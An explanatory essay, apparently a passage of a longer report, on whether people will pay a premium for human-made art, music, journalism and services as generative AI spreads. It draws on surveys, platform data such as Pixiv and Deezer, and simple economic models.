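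Rugg and colleagues surveyed 2,618 of these artists in late 2024. Four-fifths had done some paid work in the past year, and 37 percent had held at least two jobs. Those with paid work earned a median of $15,000 from their main job. More than a quarter earned less than $2,500 from it, while 23 percent earned over $50,000. For nearly three in ten, the main job was outside the arts. The median is low partly because the typical main job took only 25 hours a week.

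Official figures are much higher. Artists' median earnings in federal statistics are about $70,000, according to SMU DataArts, an American arts research centre. These statistics classify people by their main occupation, so a sculptor who mostly waits tables counts as a waiter. They also include many people in steadier professions. Nearly half of the 2.7 million artists whom the National Endowment for the Arts (2024) counted in 2022 were designers or architects. Rugg and colleagues, by contrast, left out people who only did design.

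### Working to pay for art

In most economic models, people work to pay for things they want and would otherwise prefer the time off. The Australian economist David Throsby proposed a different model for artists in 1994. His artist wants as much time as possible for her art, and takes other work only to cover her living costs. Rengers and Madden (2000), in *Living Art*, give the formula for L, the share of her working time that she spends on art:

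L = (n − b) / (n − a)

Here n is the hourly pay from her day job, a is the hourly pay from her art, and b is the average she must earn per hour worked, which lies between n and a.

Suppose an illustrator works 50 hours a week and needs $800 a week to live on, so b is $16 an hour. The table shows how much of that time she can spend drawing at different rates of pay.

| Day job, per hour | Art, per hour | Hours of art a week |
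|---|---|---|
| $20 | $10 | 20 |
| $25 | $10 | 30 |
| $20 | nothing | 10 |
| $17 | $10 | 7 |

A raise in the artist's day job leads her to draw more, because she can cover her costs in fewer hours. If AI destroys the market for her pictures, she still draws for ten hours a week, unpaid. But if AI doesn't affect that market and cuts her day wage from $20 to $17, she has only seven hours left for art. Her art may therefore depend more on how AI affects copywriting or teaching than on how it affects illustration. In Rugg and colleagues' survey, about 12 percent of working artists taught art as their main job.

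Australian artists rely heavily on other work. In *Creative work still doesn't pay the bills*, Nicholson (2024) cites a survey by Throsby and Katya Petetskaya that found artists earned an average of A$54,500 in 2021–22. Of this, A$23,200 came from creative work, A$15,300 from related work in the arts, and A$16,000 from jobs outside the arts. InDaily Queensland's *Australian artists earn only $23,200 a year from their art* (2024) adds that 78 percent of artists used personal savings to keep their practice going.

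Rengers and Madden tested the model on an earlier survey of Australian artists, from 1993. As the model predicts, artists with better-paid outside work spent more time on art. Doubling their outside wage added 2.6 hours of art a week for writers, painters and other creators, and 3.1 hours for performers. But doubling their pay from art reduced their time on art by about six hours, whereas the model predicts an increase. Rengers and Madden suggest that the sample mixed struggling artists with established ones, who treat art as a regular job and can afford to work normal hours.

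The same survey seems to show a very large meaning discount. Creators earned an average of A$8.08 an hour from art, 49 percent less than the A$15.82 they earned from work outside it. After expenses such as materials and studio rent, they lost A$1.35 for every hour of art, which raises the discount to more than 100 percent.

The true discount is probably smaller. Costs varied widely, so a few artists with very high expenses may have pulled the average down. Rengers and Madden also calculate that an extra hour of art brought in about as much as an extra hour of other work. Some artists may take outside jobs because nobody will buy more of their art, which is a shortage of customers rather than a preference for low pay.

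The hope of becoming rich or famous also keeps people in the arts. Many earn little while a few become very rich, and economists have long suspected that artists enjoy the gamble or overrate their chances. This hope matters for a forecast because a singer who loves singing will carry on if AI removes any prospect of fame, but one who was mainly hoping for a hit may give up. If enough people leave for that reason, the number of working musicians could fall even though those who remain care about music as much as ever.

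### What recording did to musicians

Machines have competed with musicians for more than a century. In 1895, Edwin Votey invented the player piano, which plays itself from a roll of punched paper. *The Jazz Singer* brought recorded sound to feature films in 1927 and threatened the musicians who accompanied silent ones. They paid for a campaign against "canned music", but cinemas stopped hiring them. But hotels and bars still hire pianists, and the player piano has almost disappeared.

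Adam Ozimek tells this history in *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*, published by the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank. He counts more than 200,000 musicians and composers in the United States, more than at any time since 1850. One reader objected in the comments that the number per head had roughly halved since 1900, estimating that the number of musicians had risen two and a half times and the population more than four and a half times.

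Both are close to the truth. The National Endowment for the Arts counted 231,000 musicians in 2022, including composers and music directors. The US population grew by a factor of 4.4, from about 76 million in 1900 to 333 million in 2022. If the reader is right about the growth in musicians, the number of musicians per person fell by about 43 percent. Americans surely hear far more music than they did in 1900, so recordings must have supplied most of the increase.

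Other counts give very different totals. Data USA's *Musicians and singers* puts the workforce at only 106,092 in 2024, partly because it uses a narrower category. Religious organisations employed 43 percent of them, more than any other industry. In Rugg and colleagues' survey, 5.5 percent of working artists said being a musician was their main paid activity. Applied to the whole adult population, that comes to roughly two million people, about nine times the official figure. Most of the difference must be people who earn something from music, but not enough or not regularly enough for the government to count it as their occupation.

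Musicians fared differently in cinemas and bars because the customers wanted different things. Cinema audiences came for the film, and its recorded score was perfectly timed and equally good in every town. Ozimek points out that people in a bar will listen to a mediocre band when they could hear Johnny Cash at home for almost nothing. The recording is better music, so g in the condition for keeping a job favours the machine, but the human premium, p, is larger. Part of that premium may be for the crowd and the dancing rather than the musicians.

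A live audience also shares the cost of the performers, as a class shares the cost of a teacher. Suppose each member of a four-piece band wants $120 for a night in a bar with 100 customers. Each customer then needs to value the band at only $4.80 more than a playlist. If the musicians enjoy playing enough to accept $60 each, the figure falls to $2.40. The meaning discount can decide whether the band is hired, because customers will pay only a small premium for live music. But each musician then earns $60 for the evening, before accounting for rehearsals and petrol. For many live performers, p will keep the work human and paid, but they won't earn enough from it to live on.

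Recording is a less reassuring precedent for studio musicians. It replaced some live performances, but musicians still had to play the music once, and they gained a new way to earn money. AI can generate the recording itself. A composer of background music for adverts is closer to the cinema pianist than to the bar band, since viewers don't watch adverts for the music or see who made it.

### Illustrators after the image generators

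The best evidence on what happens to artists when AI arrives comes from Pixiv, a Japanese site where people post anime and manga-style drawings. In October 2022, the AI writing service NovelAI added an image generator for this style that cost as little as $10 a month. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) compares how illustrators and comic artists already on the site fared afterward. Comics need the same character to look the same in every panel, which the generator couldn't do. In November, AI produced about 22 percent of new illustrations but only 4 percent of new comics.

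Compared with comic artists, illustrators posted 10.1 percent fewer pictures after the launch. The fall was 14.3 percent for commercial illustrators, who used their posts to sell subscriptions or books, and 9.4 percent for the rest. Each illustration also attracted around 30 percent fewer new bookmarks, which suggests that viewers paid less attention to them. An illustrator who posted 10 percent less and got 30 percent fewer new bookmarks on each post would have received 37 percent fewer new bookmarks overall. Because commercial illustrators turn attention into sales, their incomes may well have fallen too, although the study didn't measure income.

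Direct competition from AI seems to explain at least part of the change. Bookmarks fell most for pictures based on the games and series that AI users copied most, though the relationship was weaker for the number of uploads. The illustrators most exposed to AI began to draw characters from more series and to avoid the tags that AI users favoured, such as descriptions of hair or clothing.

Only about 0.5 percent of the established illustrators used AI for most of their posts, but more than 23,000 new illustrators who did so joined Pixiv. These newcomers posted about 15 pictures a month, compared with fewer than two for established illustrators. The site therefore had more people making pictures, and each human-made picture got less attention.

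For many amateur illustrators, attention is much of the reward for posting, so losing it makes the work less meaningful to them. This could explain why non-commercial illustrators also posted less, although they had little income to lose. But the least active half posted about 7 percent more. Kim and colleagues speculate that AI helped some of them with sketches and details.

The data end in March 2023, when Pixiv users could still spot some AI images by errors such as six-fingered hands. Image generators are much better now, and comic artists probably have much less protection. Comparing illustrators with comic artists may also understate the illustrators' losses, because any harm AI did to comic artists would narrow the gap between the two groups.

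Studies of other markets broadly agree that AI has hurt independent artists. Kim and colleagues review earlier research that found popular and professional creators posted 21 to 38 percent less. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui et al., 2024) found that freelancers in the most exposed occupations on the hiring platform Upwork lost jobs and earnings. The release of image generators had similar effects.

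Artists in the wider American labour market have fared better so far. In *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists*, Makridis (2025) found early signs that tasks were changing but no immediate harm to jobs or pay. Artists used AI mostly to develop ideas and support their creative work. Makridis warns in *Creative work in the age of generative AI* that artists may have to put in more time before their pay adjusts. A salaried art director can have AI make a rough sketch and keep her job, but a freelancer who used to sell that sketch loses the sale.

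For commissioned commercial work, the outcome depends on g. Suppose a café wants a picture for its menu and doesn't care who draws it. An illustrator who loves her work would do it for $150, and AI would cost $1. With no human premium, she gets the job only if the AI's picture is worth at least $149 less to the café than hers. That was often true in 2022, but it becomes rarer as AI improves, and she couldn't live on fees low enough to compete.

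Clients with high standards may still have a reason to hire an illustrator who works slowly by hand. Chen and colleagues found that AI reduced what illustrators gained from extra effort, and they link this to lower quality in the finished work. A publisher who wants an outstanding cover might therefore do better with the slower artist, as long as readers can see the difference.

### Half the uploads, few of the listeners

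AI's share of music uploads has grown much faster than its share of listening. The French streaming service Deezer received more than 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in November 2025, or 34 percent of its new music (Deezer, 2025). That share had reached 44 percent by the following April (Deezer, *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music*, 2026). By October 2026, Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 such tracks a day, and they made up more than half of all uploads on peak days (Wendel, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, 2026).

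These tracks accounted for only 1 to 3 percent of streams. Deezer found that up to 85 percent of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, which usually means someone used software to play a track repeatedly and collect the royalties. If that share still holds, genuine listening to AI music could be as little as 0.15 to 0.45 percent of all streams.

This doesn't show that listeners reject AI music, because Deezer makes it hard to come across. The company labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations and editors' playlists. Deezer (2026) reports that 43 percent of users who switch to it from other services already have at least one AI track in their playlists.

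The platform's rules may therefore matter as much as listeners' tastes. On Pixiv, AI pictures appeared in the same searches as human ones and drew attention away from them. Fu (2026), in *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior*, found a similar contrast between two Chinese art platforms. Artists became less active on one after it launched its own image generator, and more active, at least for a while, on the other after it banned AI art.

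Deezer also withholds royalties from streams that it identifies as fraudulent. Streaming services generally pay artists from a shared pool, so uploaders could otherwise use fake streams to take money from human musicians without attracting any real listeners. A study for CISAC, an organisation that represents creators' rights societies, estimates that nearly a quarter of creators' revenue could be at risk by 2028. This figure is a forecast, and CISAC has an interest in stronger protection for its members.

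### What is an artist's name worth?

People like art less when they think AI made it, even if they can't tell the difference. In *Humans versus AI*, Bellaiche and colleagues (2023) showed people AI-generated paintings randomly labelled as the work of a human or an AI. Participants rated the ones labelled human as more likeable, beautiful and profound, and as worth more, but they didn't have to buy any. In other research, with real money at stake, the label made no clear difference to what customers would pay for computer games, while scarcity raised the value of human-made art prints more than it did for AI-generated ones.

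Listeners report similar preferences. Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in eight countries for Deezer in October 2025, and 80 percent wanted clear labels on fully AI-generated music. When they heard two AI songs and one human song without labels, 97 percent couldn't tell which were AI. If passing meant classifying all three correctly, someone guessing at random would fail 87.5 percent of the time, so the result is less striking than it sounds.

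In the same survey, 45 percent of streaming users said they would like to filter out AI music. Deezer plans to offer a switch for this by the end of 2026. How many people use it will be better evidence than the survey, because it will measure behavior. But the switch is free, so even wide use wouldn't prove that listeners would pay more for human music.

For well-known artists, the deciding term is again p, but the premium belongs to one person rather than to human artists in general. Ozimek mentions a supposed Picasso that sold for $2 million before it turned out to be a forgery. The forgery was a perfect visual copy, presumably painted by a person, but the buyer had paid for Picasso's work, and another human's work was worth very little. A fan who buys a singer's new album likewise wants that singer's music, not the best available song by any human.

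Better AI doesn't threaten this kind of premium directly, since even a perfect imitation isn't by the artist the fan wants. Known artists can also prove their authorship more easily than strangers can, through their websites, galleries and concerts. But new artists have to become known first, and many illustrators have done so by posting pictures online and taking small commissions, which is where AI competes hardest. Established artists may keep their incomes for decades while newcomers find it much harder to join them.

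## Will readers pay for journalism by humans?

Some readers will pay for human journalism, but probably too few to support all current reporters. People say they are far more comfortable with news made by journalists than with news made by AI, yet fewer than one in five have paid access to any news. Even readers who value a reporter's work can often get her findings elsewhere for free within minutes. Columnists with a loyal following have better prospects, because a summary is a poor substitute for the column itself.

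### What reporters give up

Public relations is a useful comparison for journalists' pay because it needs many of the same skills and reporters often move into it. The Pew Research Center found that US reporters earned a median of $35,600 in 2013, 35 percent less than the $54,940 for public relations specialists. By 2024, the medians were about $60,000 and $70,000, according to government figures, a gap of 14 percent.

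As with teachers, the pay gap has changed too much to be a good measure of the meaning discount. The official category changed slightly between 2013 and 2024, and many of the worst-paid jobs, such as those on small local papers, may have disappeared. When a paper that pays its reporters $30,000 closes, the median for the remaining reporters goes up even if nobody gets a raise. The freelancers Cassar and Meier describe, who accept lower pay for autonomy, are better evidence of a discount.

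Most journalists seem to like the work. In a 2022 Pew survey of nearly 12,000 American journalists, about 70 percent were satisfied with their jobs and 77 percent would choose the same career again. The survey left out people who had quit, so it probably overstates how much people who try journalism like it.

### Newsrooms were shrinking before AI

Pew counted about 114,000 newsroom employees in the United States in 2008 and 85,000 in 2020. Newspapers lost more than half of their newsroom jobs over that period. The main cause of the decline was that advertising moved to search engines and social media. American newspapers' advertising revenue fell from about $49 billion in 2005 to less than $10 billion in 2020. Generative AI played no part, since ChatGPT didn't come out until late 2022. In 2024, the government counted about 49,000 jobs for reporters and news analysts, a narrower group that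 excludes editors and photographers.

The causes of more recent layoffs are harder to separate. Business Insider cut about a fifth of its staff in May 2025. Its chief executive blamed sharp falls in traffic but also promised to use more AI. The *Washington Post* cut about a third of its staff in February 2026. Its search traffic had fallen, but it had also lost more than 250,000 subscribers in 2024, after its owner stopped it from endorsing a presidential candidate.

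AI can eliminate reporters' jobs by doing their work or by taking their readers. So far, the loss of readers may matter more. *Will News Find Them With Generative AI?* explains that people can get information from an AI system, often taken from journalism, without visiting the site that published it. The publisher then loses the clicks and advertising views that paid for the reporting. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that people who use AI for information say they visit news sites less as a result, and use search engines even less. We can't determine from these self-reports how many of the recent layoffs AI caused.

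### Who do people want to make the news?

The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford University, asks people every year how comfortable they are with news made using different amounts of AI. For its *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries. Only 12 percent were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, and 21 percent with news made mostly by AI under human oversight. By comparison, 43 percent were comfortable with news made mostly by a person with some help from AI, and 62 percent with news made without AI.

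These answers barely changed over a year of rapid progress in AI. *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2026) found that 12 percent of respondents were comfortable with news made entirely by AI and 19 percent with news made by AI under human oversight. The share comfortable with human-made news rose to 67 percent, but some of that increase may be because the survey added Australia, Finland and Norway.

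Human oversight may reassure people so little because they doubt it happens. In the 2025 survey, only 33 percent thought journalists always or often checked AI output before publishing it. Among people who strongly trusted the news, 57 percent thought so, compared with 19 percent of those who strongly distrusted it. A newspaper that readers already trust can therefore probably use more AI without losing them.

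Comfort also depends on the task. More than half of respondents were happy for AI to correct spelling and grammar or to translate, but only 30 percent were comfortable with AI rewriting a story for different audiences, and only 19 percent with an artificial presenter or author. In the 2026 survey, discomfort was especially high for commentary and opinion (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news*).

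None of these questions mentioned a price. Simon and colleagues found that 18 percent of people had paid access to news, the same share as had paid access to AI. Even if everyone with paid access to news was comfortable with human journalism, nearly three-quarters of the people comfortable with it had no paid access to news. People also expect AI to make news cheaper to produce, so some may feel they should pay less for AI-made news without wanting to pay more for news made by humans.

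### What readers do

People's habits are changing faster than their opinions. In the six countries that the Reuters Institute has surveyed since 2024, the share of people who get news from AI each week has risen from 3 to 9 percent. Across all nine countries in the survey, 72 percent of these users trust the answers, according to Simon. But more people use AI for information in general because it is fast and easy (64 percent) than because they find it more reliable than other sources (21 percent).

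Many more people come across AI summaries without looking for them. In 2026, 57 percent had seen an AI-generated search answer in the past week. Among people in the 2025 survey who had seen such answers, a third said they always or often clicked through to the sources, and 28 percent said they rarely or never did. Someone can be uncomfortable with AI-made news and still read the summary at the top of the page because it's there and answers the question.

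In experiments, labeling an article as AI-written lowers readers' opinion of it more clearly than it changes their behavior. *AI-Generated Content in Cross-Domain Applications* (2025) reviews experiments in which readers often rated AI-written news as equal to human-written news in clarity, grammar and amount of information. Telling readers that AI wrote an article can make it seem less credible even if every fact is right. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) calls this a "transparency dilemma", since publishers disclose their use of AI partly to win trust. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), which used articles about universal basic income, the labels made the content seem less accurate but had few wider effects.

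Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, came closer to measuring demand. They showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either a news agency photo or a matching AI image, and varied whether the photo had a credit and the image had a label. Average demand for the outlet's newsletter hardly changed. Many participants couldn't remember where the picture came from, and readers are unlikely to pay extra for something they don't notice. Readers might care more about who wrote the article than about who made the picture.

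### An experiment at a German newspaper

AI-generated fake news could increase demand for trusted newspapers. According to beSpacific's *Trusted news sites may benefit in an internet full of AI-generated fakes*, the economist Filipe Campante suspected that trustworthiness would become valuable once it was scarce. He and his colleagues tested the idea with *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a large German daily.

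Campante, Durante and colleagues, in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, showed a random group of *Süddeutsche Zeitung* readers how hard it is to tell real images from AI-generated ones. These readers' concern about misinformation rose by 0.3 standard deviations, and they trusted the news slightly less, including *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. Yet their daily visits to the newspaper's digital content rose by 2.5 percent immediately afterward. Five months later, the newspaper had kept 1.1 percent more of them as subscribers than it otherwise would have, which cut the number leaving by about a third.

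This is the best evidence that concern about AI can bring in money for journalism, because it tracks real subscriptions. The figures imply that about 33 in every 1,000 subscribers would normally have left in that time, and that only 22 did. Suppose a newspaper has 250,000 subscribers who each pay €20 a month, and a reporter costs it €5,000 a month. If the effect reached every subscriber, the newspaper would keep 2,750 more subscribers and could afford 11 more reporters for as long as those subscribers stayed.

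Campante and colleagues' result supports the idea that readers will pay more for a trusted name, but they didn't test whether readers would pay for human work as such. Subscribers may have stayed because they expected the newspaper to check its pictures, and they might be just as loyal if it used AI to do the checking. The premium benefits reporters only if the newspaper needs them to keep that trust. A new website wouldn't have a trusted name, even if it were staffed entirely by people.

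### Which parts of the job can AI do?

Suppose a reporter hears that a care home is leaving residents without food at night. She has to persuade people to talk to her, check what they say, and write the story. A columnist may then argue about who should resign.

AI is a good substitute for much of the writing in journalism. It can turn a reporter's notes into a clear article for almost nothing, and readers often can't tell that AI wrote it. Journalists who mostly rewrite press releases, match results or company accounts offer little beyond that writing.

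AI can do part of the checking. It can compare ten years of inspection reports far faster than the reporter can, and may find inconsistencies in the home's staffing records. But the records won't show whether the manager knew, and someone has to put the accusation to him. The publisher also needs a person to take responsibility if the story is wrong and the home sues.

AI has the most trouble getting facts that nobody has written down. A nurse who could lose her job for talking to a reporter may want to meet the reporter first, perhaps several times. She has good reason to want a particular person's promise to keep her name secret, though an AI system could phone her, and some people might find it easier to confide in a machine.

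Readers' preference for human writers matters most in commentary. AI can produce a competent argument for any position, but many people read a columnist to find out what she thinks, and they may have argued with her in their heads for years. The surveys suggest that people want AI least in commentary.

### Everyone can use the facts

Readers may value the care home story highly and still not pay for it. Copyright protects the reporter's wording but not the facts she found, so other sites can report them as soon as she publishes. Those facts are what economists call a public good, because one person's use leaves no less for others and it is hard to keep out people who don't pay. A newspaper can put its article behind a paywall, but not the news that the home has lost its licence. Rivals have always rewritten each other's stories, and AI does it instantly for each reader who asks.

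The condition for keeping a job assumes that an employer can collect everything the work is worth to customers. Suppose instead that a publisher can collect only a share r. An hour of the reporter's work then leaves it with r(v + p) − w, and an hour's worth of AI work leaves it with r(v + g) − c. It prefers her, at a wage she will accept, only if

u − m ≤ c + r(p − g)

It must also be able to cover her wage, which requires

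u − m ≤ r(v + p)

Suppose a columnist's readers together value an hour of her work at $150 more than equally good work by AI, which costs $1. If the publisher could collect that full $150 from readers, it could pay her up to $151 an hour. If it could collect only a fifth, it could pay her at most $31, so she would keep her job if she accepted $27.20 but not if she wanted $38.

Under the second condition, a reporter can lose her job even when no machine could replace her. Suppose the care home investigation takes 200 hours, and 100,000 people would each value knowing the result at 50 cents, which makes the story worth $50,000. A reporter who wants $38 an hour costs $7,600, so the publisher has to collect at least 15.2 percent of the story's value to pay her. If it collects 20 percent, it makes a profit. If AI summaries cut its share to 12 percent, it gets $6,000, which is enough only for a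 reporter who accepts the 32 percent discount, and at 10 percent it gets $5,000, which is too little even for her.

A large meaning discount is therefore more useful to reporters than to workers whose main problem is cheap AI. It can keep an investigation going when income falls somewhat short, but it won't save a newsroom whose income keeps falling. People willing to report for free can always continue, but reporting would no longer be their paid job.

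### Other ways to pay reporters

Donations avoid part of the problem, because a donor may want the facts to spread. About 300 people giving $25 each could pay for the care home investigation, and they lose nothing if other sites repeat it. ProPublica, an American nonprofit newsroom, runs largely on donations, and the *Guardian* asks for contributions from people who could read it for free. But few people will give $25 for a story worth 50 cents to them personally, so donors have to care whether other people are informed. They may care more about national scandals than about a care home two counties away.

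A government can collect the money from everyone who benefits. Britain funds the BBC mainly through a compulsory licence fee on households that watch live television or use the BBC's streaming service. Public funding pays for reporting that readers would never buy separately, but it makes reporters' jobs depend on the politicians they cover. In July 2025, the US Congress cancelled about $1.1 billion that it had already approved for public broadcasting.

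Individual writers can sell newsletters directly to their readers. If a subscription costs $60 a year and fees take 13 percent, a writer would need about 1,150 subscribers to bring in $60,000, roughly what the median American reporter earns. She would still have to pay for her own health insurance and holidays. If one reader in twenty pays, she needs an audience of 23,000.

Newsletters suit columnists better than investigators. A columnist can write every week about events that other people have reported, and her subscribers pay for her view of them. An investigator may publish nothing for three months, and then other outlets may repeat her findings within an hour. She may also need a lawyer, whose cost a newspaper can spread across fifty reporters. A move from newspapers to newsletters could therefore shift paid jobs from reporting the news to commenting on it.

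### Reporters, rewriters and columnists

Whether journalism jobs survive depends on how much of the premium p someone actually pays. Columnists with a following can collect enough of their premium to stay in paid work, and the best known will earn a good living. Journalists who mainly rewrite other people's material have almost no premium to collect, and AI's low cost will probably end most of their jobs.

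AI is still a weak competitor to investigative and local reporters, so they could keep their jobs even if readers paid little or no premium for human work, as long as publishers could charge for the value readers already get from the reporting. Without donors, public money or a large subscriber base, many of these reporters won't earn a living from their work, even if readers strongly prefer human journalists.

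## If spending shifts to human services, will there be enough paid work?

People will probably always want some things done by another person, but that work may not pay enough to live on. As people get richer, they tend to spend a larger share of their income on services such as restaurant meals and education, so automation could create jobs in those fields while it destroys others. But people who lose other jobs will compete for this work, and some people with another source of income will do it for very little. Pay will therefore depend heavily on how widely the income from AI is shared.

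### Why richer people buy more human services

In April 2026, Imas set out the optimistic case. AI makes goods cheaper, which leaves households with more money to spend, and he expects much of it to go to what he calls the relational sector. The sector includes goods and services whose value depends partly on who provides them, such as teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare and live performance.

Imas compares this shift with the decline of farming. About 40 percent of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2 percent do now. Machines made food cheap, but people could only eat so much, so they spent the savings on manufactured goods and later on services. Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri estimated in 2021 that rising incomes, rather than changing prices, explain over 75 percent of such shifts between industries. Imas concludes that richer people would buy more human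 services even if AI made those services cheaper too.

How far spending shifts depends on the income elasticity of human services, which is the percentage change in spending on them when income rises by 1 percent. Suppose a household earns $50,000 a year and spends $5,000 of it on human services, and the elasticity is 1.5. If its income doubles to $100,000, its spending on human services will rise to about $14,100, or from 10 to 14 percent of its budget.

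Household budgets suggest that the elasticity is above 1. In 2022, the richest fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth, and the gap was much larger for eating out, entertainment and education. Imas also cites Joachim Hubmer's finding that richer households spend a larger share of their budgets on goods and services that take a lot of labour to produce. These figures are an imperfect measure of demand for human contact, because a restaurant bill also pays for the food and the rent. Imas's estimate that nearly 50 million Americans work in relational fields has the same problem, because many of them spend much of the day on paperwork, cooking or cleaning, which customers may be happy to leave to a machine.

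Imas doesn't claim that the labour share, the fraction of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital, will stay at its present level. It may fall even as relational jobs grow. Workers needn't become poorer as a result. If national income triples while the labour share falls from 60 to 30 percent, workers' total pay still rises by half. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) shows that the labour share can fall while total pay rises when AI replaces workers fairly easily, but not too easily. Imas is less hopeful about poorer countries, many of which depend on making standard goods for rich ones.

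### Waiters and wage subsidies

Adam Ozimek, the economist at EIG who wrote about the player piano, makes a similar argument using jobs that machines could have done years ago. Since 2013, tablets on restaurant tables have let diners order and pay without a waiter, but the United States still has 1.9 million waiters. Official forecasts show that number falling by only 1 percent over the next decade.

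The example is weaker than it looks, because restaurants that use tablets still need people to carry plates. Ozimek's better evidence is that expensive restaurants are less likely to use tablets and often employ extra staff to pull out chairs or advise on wine. Customers pay more for this help even though they could easily do without it.

Ozimek accepts that AI could push many people's pay below the least they would work for. He wants governments to redistribute income, which would also give more people the money to buy human services, and to subsidise wages. If the government adds b dollars an hour to a worker's pay, the condition for keeping her job becomes

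u − m ≤ c + p − g + b

Take the writer who would accept $38 an hour and competes with equally good AI at $1 an hour. If customers will pay a $30 premium for a human writer, a subsidy of $7 keeps her employed. If they will pay no premium, the subsidy has to be $37, which is almost her whole wage. As Ozimek says, a wage subsidy works only if some demand for human work remains.

### How a mild preference could come to dominate

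Even a weak preference for human work could eventually take up most of people's spending. The economist Philip Trammell, in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, shows how, although he doubts that it will happen. He discusses human-intrinsic goods, which by their nature include a human's work, such as a concert by human musicians. In his example, a person's happiness, u, is

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

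Here K is the quantity of machine-made goods she has and L is the quantity of human-intrinsic ones. Machines can give her up to 10 units of happiness and human work only 1, so she could live well without any human work.

In a competitive market, prices are proportional to the extra happiness people get from one more unit. For machine-made goods that is 10e^(−K), and for human work it is e^(−L). Labour's share of spending is therefore

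Le^(−L) / (Le^(−L) + 10Ke^(−K))

Suppose L stays at 1, because the number of people doesn't grow, while machines produce more and more.

| Machine-made goods per person (K) | Share of spending on human work |
|---|---|
| 2 | 12% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 99% |

At K = 10, she still gets about 94 percent of her happiness from machine-made goods. But she has so many of them that another one is worth almost nothing to her, so their price collapses and she spends nearly all her money on human services. Trammell points out that standard growth models tend to leave out this possibility because they usually lump all goods together as "output" and assume that people divide their budgets the same way however rich they become.

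### Why machines may keep winning the money

The example assumes that machines only make more of the same goods, but they will also make new ones. Trammell imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000 predicting that people would one day have all the horses, cheese and yurts they wanted and spend the rest of their money on songs. People today spend almost nothing on songs by comparison, largely because inventors created new goods like cars and smartphones. Coca-Cola Original's share of American soda sales also fell, from over 50 percent in 1940 to under 20 percent today, as companies invented other drinks.

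To allow for new goods, Trammell replaces the fixed limit of 10 with a number N that rises as people or machines invent things:

u = N(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Suppose N and K both start at 10 and L is 1. Human work then gets 9 percent of spending. If K rises to 100 and nobody invents anything, N stays at 10 and human work's share rises to 99 percent. If inventions raise N to 100 as well, human work's share falls to 1 percent. The outcome depends almost entirely on whether new goods are invented as fast as the supply of old ones grows, and advanced AI should be good at inventing them.

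People may also spend their extra money on scarce things other than human work, such as natural beaches, historical artefacts and restricted-access road lanes, which are hard to multiply. Other goods keep their value because people use them to compete. If both sides in a lawsuit buy twice as much legal help from AI, neither gains an advantage or can safely cut back. Trammell notes that the arts, entertainment and recreation make up only 1.1 percent of American GDP, slightly less than mining, and that wages in that sector make up less than 0.6 percent of GDP.

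Trammell's third reason is that people have limited time, so he expects better machine-made experiences to make human ones less attractive. If an hour with a human comedian is worth 1 unit of happiness and an hour of machine-made entertainment is worth 1.2, nobody who cares only about enjoyment will go to see the comedian, even if the ticket is free.

This is a serious problem for performers but much less of one for teachers and carers. A father doesn't give up his evening when a teacher looks after his son, and a daughter gains time when someone else sits with her elderly mother. Better entertainment would make that free time more valuable, so they might pay more for this help. But a machine that cared for the child or the mother equally well would save them the same time, so human carers would still need a premium of their own.

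### Do today's rich show how everyone will spend?

Imas suggests looking at what billionaires buy now, which includes handmade clothes, original art and meals cooked by personal chefs. If AI makes everyone richer, more people may want the same things.

In a comment under Imas's essay, Trammell objected that this confuses getting richer with living in a more advanced economy. The rich have probably spent more than the poor on human-made things since the Dark Ages. People are now hundreds of times richer, but still spend almost nothing on human performers. He argues that an American on $40,000 in 2026 doesn't spend money like someone in medieval England with 40 times the average income, because she can buy things that didn't exist then. Today's billionaires' spending may likewise be a poor guide to what ordinary people will buy from advanced AI.

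Imas answers part of this in his essay. Performers are a small part of the relational sector, which also includes education and care. He also thinks artisans lost their customers to factories because most households were too poor to turn down a cheap shirt, so demand could return once people can easily afford the basics. And unlike a medieval lord, a modern billionaire can choose from a huge range of machine-made goods and still hires a chef. But Trammell is worried about goods that nobody has invented yet, which the billionaire can't choose today.

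Imas and Trammell also read Hubmer's research differently, though both readings are accurate. Imas takes it to show that growth increases demand for labour-intensive goods. Trammell stresses that the American labour share fell anyway, because new uses for capital outweighed this effect. Billionaires' budgets are probably a reasonable guide to spending over the next few years, while most of what people can buy is still familiar. They become less useful the faster AI invents alternatives.

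Trammell concludes that a preference for human work will probably slow the fall in the labour share without reversing it. He adds that wages could rise even if the labour share falls, and that the share could stay up just because a few top entertainers earn enormous sums. So neither essay shows what an ordinary tutor or carer will earn.

### When everyone wants the same jobs

More spending on human services raises pay only if demand for workers grows faster than the number of people who want the jobs. In an example with invented numbers, families in a city hire 2,000 − 40w tutors at an hourly wage of w dollars, and 40w people are willing to tutor. Supply and demand are equal at $25 an hour, with 1,000 tutors. AI then eliminates the jobs of many copywriters and analysts, and 400 of them decide to tutor at any wage.

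| Situation | Hourly pay | Tutors employed |
|---|---|---|
| Before | $25 | 1,000 |
| 400 displaced workers join | $20 | 1,200 |
| They join, and families want 400 more tutors at any given wage | $25 | 1,400 |

If demand doesn't change, pay falls by 20 percent and 200 of the original tutors leave. The number of tutoring jobs still grows by a fifth, but tutors as a group earn less than before. To keep pay at $25, families would have to spend 40 percent more on tutoring, which would be hard when some of the parents have lost their own jobs.

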